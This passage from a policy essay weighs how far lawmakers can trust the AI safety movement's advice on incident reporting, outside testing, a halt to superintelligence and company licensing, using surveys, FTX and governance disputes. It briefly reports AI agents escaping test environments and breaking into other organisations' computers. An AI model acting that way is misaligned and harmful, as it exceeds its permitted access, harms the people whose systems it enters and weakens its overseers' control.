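The best-known evidence from outside the movement is the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, in which over half of the AI researchers put the risk of extinction or something like it at 10 percent or more. But AI Impacts, which ran the survey and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, itself studies existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the previous year's edition for its links to effective altruism and for the way it asked about extinction.

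Katja Grace, who leads the group, answers such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, using the 2023 results. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. About 15 percent of the researchers replied, and 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the survey mentioned extinction. She also looked separately at researchers who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was 5 percent, the same as everyone else's. If worried people had been overrepresented, leaving them out should have lowered the figure.

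That seems a good answer to the charge of bias. It helps less in deciding how seriously to take the number, because someone who has barely thought about a question may say 5 percent mainly to avoid ruling anything out.

A larger survey seems to point the other way. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in the summer of 2024 to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk, and 4 percent named alignment and control, a separate category. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 percent. Of the 4,260 people in the final sample, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them. But fewer than 8 percent of the people invited started the survey, and about 4 percent ended up in the results.

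The two surveys conflict less than they appear to, because one asked how likely a disaster is and the other asked what people worry about most. A researcher can put a 10 percent chance on extinction and still worry more about scams that she is sure will happen. Both surveys predate this year's escapes by AI agents. In a newer survey, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI.

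People in national security also worry about AI. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes its survey of 111 practitioners and policymakers. Sixty-one percent thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the highest level they would accept to keep pursuing American leadership in AI. The survey closed before the recent incidents.

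Outsiders seem to be less worried than insiders. In a February 2026 survey, 59 of the movement's leaders and thinkers gave a median estimate of a 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. A lawmaker who ignored all of them would still find many researchers who think the danger is real, but fewer who think it is overwhelming. That is enough to support a law on testing without the movement's input, but probably not a permanent ban.

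### FTX and guilt by association

Critics often add FTX to the movement's record. A jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud in November 2023, a year after the exchange collapsed. He had invested in Anthropic and funded a good deal of AI safety work through his foundation, the FTX Future Fund, so he belongs in that record. But his crime was taking his customers' money, which had nothing to do with AI.

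People in the movement bear different amounts of blame for FTX. The leaders of effective altruism who did too little about the 2018 warning misjudged Sam Bankman-Fried's character, and lawmakers should remember that if the same people vouch for somebody else. A researcher who accepted a Future Fund grant in early 2022 made a much smaller mistake, since large venture capital firms with the staff to check Bankman-Fried's accounts had trusted him too. An engineer who joined the movement in 2024 because she was worried about AI agents made no decision about FTX, so discounting her advice on testing because of Bankman-Fried is guilt by association.

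The argument for shared responsibility is harder to dismiss. A community that praises its leaders, spends their money and asks few questions has some responsibility for what they do, even if most members only watched. Ngo makes this argument about the AI companies, and it applies to FTX at least as well, because the warning came four years before it collapsed.

There is also some evidence that people in the movement copy their leaders' opinions. Four of the 17 interviewees thought too many people in the movement don't think for themselves. One, Ole Jorgensen, suspected lots of people defer without realising it, and another, Alex Turner, complained of "hero worship". If they're right, an adviser who had nothing to do with the OpenAI grant may still have picked up his views from the people who made it.

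A congressional aide can look into this for each adviser, unlike guilt by association. She can ask what an adviser said about OpenAI in 2017 or FTX in 2021, and which of the movement's leaders he has contradicted in public. Daniel Kokotajlo has a good answer because he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, even though, according to Alexander, refusing could have cost him $2 million. Many younger advisers will have no answer because they were still at school in those years.

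Failing to speak up is a fault, but it matters more for some kinds of advice than others. It suggests that the movement might be slow to admit that a law it had campaigned for was doing harm. It's a much weaker reason to doubt a member's account of what a model did in a test. A legislator worried about slow admissions of harm could write into the law an independent review by a set date.

### What the decisions required

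The disputed decisions required different skills. Funding OpenAI meant judging how its founders would behave once they had money and rivals. The people who designed Anthropic's trust had to create a form of control that would survive the company's growth. Christiano's team had to guess who would profit from a research method. OpenAI's directors needed solid evidence against Altman and some idea of how 770 employees would react to his dismissal.

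Hardly any of this is useful for explaining to a committee how an AI agent got out of its test environment. But skill at predicting what companies do under commercial pressure does carry over, because any AI law has to work on people who have a lot of money and good reasons to get round it. The movement's worst mistakes were in making these predictions. It trusted Google to honour a contract, OpenAI to remain a charity in spirit, and Anthropic to stay behind the frontier. So the record counts most against advice that depends on a company's good faith.

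Attitudes to risk may also carry over, which could be a problem. Ngo has warned effective altruists that hits-based giving is the wrong model for AI regulation, where they have to make sure their effect is good, not just big. A bad statute is harder to end than a grant that achieves nothing, because it stays in force until enough legislators vote to repeal it.

### Incident reporting and outside testing

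Mandatory incident reporting requires very little trust in whoever proposes it. Under such a law, a company has to tell the government about incidents such as its AI agents breaking into somebody else's computers. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report the most serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

An adviser who recommends this has to be right that such incidents happen and that companies won't always volunteer the details. Anyone can check the first point. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all intruded on other organisations' systems within several months. On the second point, Anthropic later walked back a letter to Congress about its own incidents, which is a reason to want the facts as well as the company's explanation.

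The adviser's judgment matters more in deciding what counts as an incident. Officials will get too many trivial reports if the threshold is too low, and companies can leave out things that matter if it's too high. But officials can compare a year of reports with what victims and journalists have found, then adjust the threshold. If the adviser was wrong about the danger, the main downside is some extra paperwork. Somebody who thinks the movement's judgment is terrible could still support reporting, and perhaps should, since it would give lawmakers facts that don't depend on that judgment.

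Outside testing requires more trust, because somebody has to choose which dangers to test for, which results are unacceptable and who does the testing. Officials already make decisions like these. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials had decided that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's best models, which export controls had taken off the market in June.

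Outsiders can check much of this work. A second laboratory can repeat a test, and the company can dispute the result. Critics can argue about the cut-off if the government publishes it. It's much harder to check whether the tests cover the right dangers, because a model that passes all of them may still do something nobody thought to test for.

There is also a practical difficulty, since many of the people who know how to run these tests come from the movement, and some, like Christiano, have worked for the companies they would be testing. Using several testers and disclosing their past employers would help. The movement's record supports such rules, but it does little to justify letting the companies test their own models.

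### A halt to superintelligence

The case for a halt depends far more on the judgment of the adviser, who has to be right that superintelligence is dangerous enough to stop, that governments can enforce the halt, and that stopping won't make things worse later.

People disagree about whether governments could enforce a halt to AI development. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in frontier training at a public panel in November, and that the brain-implant entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, thinks that governments can stop AI if they target the chips. People with no connection to the movement can help settle this. Chip engineers know how few factories can make the most advanced processors, and export-control officials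 know how often smugglers evade the controls.

A halt's effect on safety is harder to check. Nora Belrose, one of the 17 interviewees, argued that researchers would have only weak models to study during a halt, that progress might be dangerously fast once it ended, and that some developers would move to places with looser rules. Nobody can test the first two claims before a halt.

After a halt, someone has to decide when AI development can resume. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests asking American and Chinese experts how best to deal with each risk, as a step towards agreeing on what would make it safe to continue. It predicts that such a survey would currently produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. A lawmaker who votes for a halt is therefore relying on some expert's judgment both to start it and to end it.

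Public support can't replace that judgment. In a Data for Progress poll reported by Common Dreams, 68 percent of likely voters supported the Sanders–Casar plan. Voters are entitled to decide how much risk to accept, but they can't tell Congress how large the risk is.

A lawmaker could vote for a halt without trusting the movement very much. She may think the 5 percent chance of extinction that researchers gave in 2023 is too high, and a government can lift a mistaken halt. Her opponents can answer that a long halt would also harm people, such as patients who would have benefited from new medicines, and that an agency with the power to stop research may be hard to abolish. Neither argument has much to do with who funded OpenAI. But she still needs advice on whether a halt would reduce the risk, and an adviser's poor record of predicting how AI developers respond is relevant to that.

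### Power or money for a trusted company

Few people openly propose favouring a company because it is more careful than its competitors. But the idea can be implicit in other proposals, such as a licence that only two or three companies could get, or a law that lets a developer approve its own models because it has a good safety team.

The advice then depends almost entirely on the adviser's opinion of the people who run the company, and on whether those people can keep their promises when doing so becomes expensive. Outsiders can check little of this in advance, and the company will already have the money or the licence by the time its behaviour shows whether the adviser was right.

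This is also the judgment that people in the movement made about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The first two disappointed most of them, and they are still arguing about the third. The record should count almost in full against this kind of advice, even when the adviser has no shares in the company and sincerely believes it is different, because several of the earlier backers sincerely believed the same of theirs.

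### Failed self-governance as a case for law

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley concluded from their defeat that governments should step in, a lesson most critics of the movement don't draw. They wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that if any company could have governed itself safely, it should have been OpenAI, and that their experience had convinced them that self-governance couldn't reliably withstand the profit motive.

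They argue that the critics' evidence is a reason to prefer a law with penalties to another promise. Google's agreement with DeepMind, the board seat at OpenAI and Anthropic's commitment to stop all failed to bind the companies for long, and no outsider could enforce them. People who failed to restrain companies through friendship and board seats can also learn from that failure that these are the wrong methods.

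The companies' own employees give much the same explanation in their July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), pointing out that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Martin has a very different background, having helped run the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he also thinks that competing incentives could make an industry slowdown unlikely.

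Toner and McCauley's own case proves less than they claim. The directors prepared badly, and a more competent board might have won, so the episode can't show that self-governance was bound to fail. The DeepMind case is better evidence, because its founders negotiated well and still lost.

The failure of private promises also doesn't show that laws will work. Companies that weakened their own policies will lobby to weaken statutes, and some of them have more lawyers than the agencies that would regulate them. David Krueger told the *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewer that passing a law may not be enough if people don't regard it as legitimate, and gave speed limits as an example. Another interviewee, Ben Cottier, conceded that regulation could slow careful countries and let a reckless one get there first. The movement had the same problem with companies, on a smaller scale.

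### Whether the movement understands governments

An obvious reply to Toner and McCauley is that people who misread companies may also misread governments. The movement's political work gives some support to this.

For years, most members of the AI safety movement hardly tried to influence governments. Three of the 17 interviewees said the movement had underestimated what public opinion and legislation could achieve, and Jamie Bernardi blamed a general mistrust of government among rationalists. Neglecting governments was a strategic mistake, and it probably helps explain why so much of the movement's effort went into companies.

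Effective altruists were clumsy when they entered electoral politics. In 2022, a political committee funded mainly by Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who ran for Congress in Oregon mostly on preventing pandemics. The money became an issue in the campaign, and Flynn lost the Democratic primary by about two to one. People from the movement later contributed to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but they had too few allies in the next administration to stop Trump from revoking it on his first day back in office.

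The movement's record in legislatures is better. SB 1047 failed, but a year later California passed SB 53, a narrower law. The movement's campaigners were also among the opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected.

The movement seems to have judged public opinion fairly well too. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (October 2025) reported that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation, similar to the rules for medicines. A campaign group's poll is easy to doubt, but Hendrix found five national polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 percent of respondents thought that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The movement can't claim much credit for that, because people were probably persuaded more by AI agents breaking into other people's computers than by any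 campaign.

These political failures also did less damage than critics might expect. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 left California roughly where it had been before, whereas helping to create a competitor can worsen a race the movement fears. A harmful law that the movement had helped pass would be better evidence against its advice, but the laws it has supported are too new for anyone to say whether they do more good than harm.

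### The records of other advisers

Goldman's novice has to compare experts, so the movement's rivals need the same scrutiny. The AI companies' record on self-regulation is poor. Google and Anthropic dropped public commitments, and OpenAI reportedly gave alignment research far less computing power than it had promised.

Critics cite some of these same events as evidence that the movement was foolish to trust the companies. The events may reflect badly on the movement's judgment, but they aren't a reason to let the companies write the rules, just as a bank's bad loan isn't a reason to let the borrower write its lending rules.

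Other industries have tried to regulate themselves, with discouraging results. After the Bhopal disaster, American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than companies outside it. They blamed the lack of real penalties for members who fell short.

The AI companies' advice also changes. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and its testing requirements in 2024, but two years later it was promising to let outside evaluators in. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes how, by September 2026, AI companies wanted somebody to slow them all down. By then Dean Ball, one of SB 1047's sharpest critics, had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures and wrote that a genuine loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act". He may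 have had good reasons for his view, and a warning from an old opponent of the movement counts for more than another one from a member. But lawmakers who took the industry's advice in 2024 would have been wise to ask how long the industry would stand by it.

The Trump administration's advice depends on a prediction about Beijing. The Treasury replied to the companies that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". That may be true, but Altman told Musk something similar in 2015, a few months before they founded OpenAI. Officials who rely on this prediction should have to say what China would do if the United States offered a deal, and how well they have predicted China's decisions before.

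O'Donovan and colleagues suggest being sceptical of anyone who assesses a technology while holding a political or financial stake in it. This would count against Amodei and Tallinn, but also against Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. LeCun isn't worried about AI, and he runs a $3 billion AI company.

University researchers do better on this test, although some of them take money from companies or from the movement. Their weakness is that they said very little for a long time. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic who attended a FAR.AI event in October, explains that their field had become wary of speculation after earlier generations promised too much and lost their reputation. The author thinks much less speculation is needed now because so many of the capabilities already exist. Academics who avoided the subject made none of the movement's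 mistakes, but they gave lawmakers very little warning.
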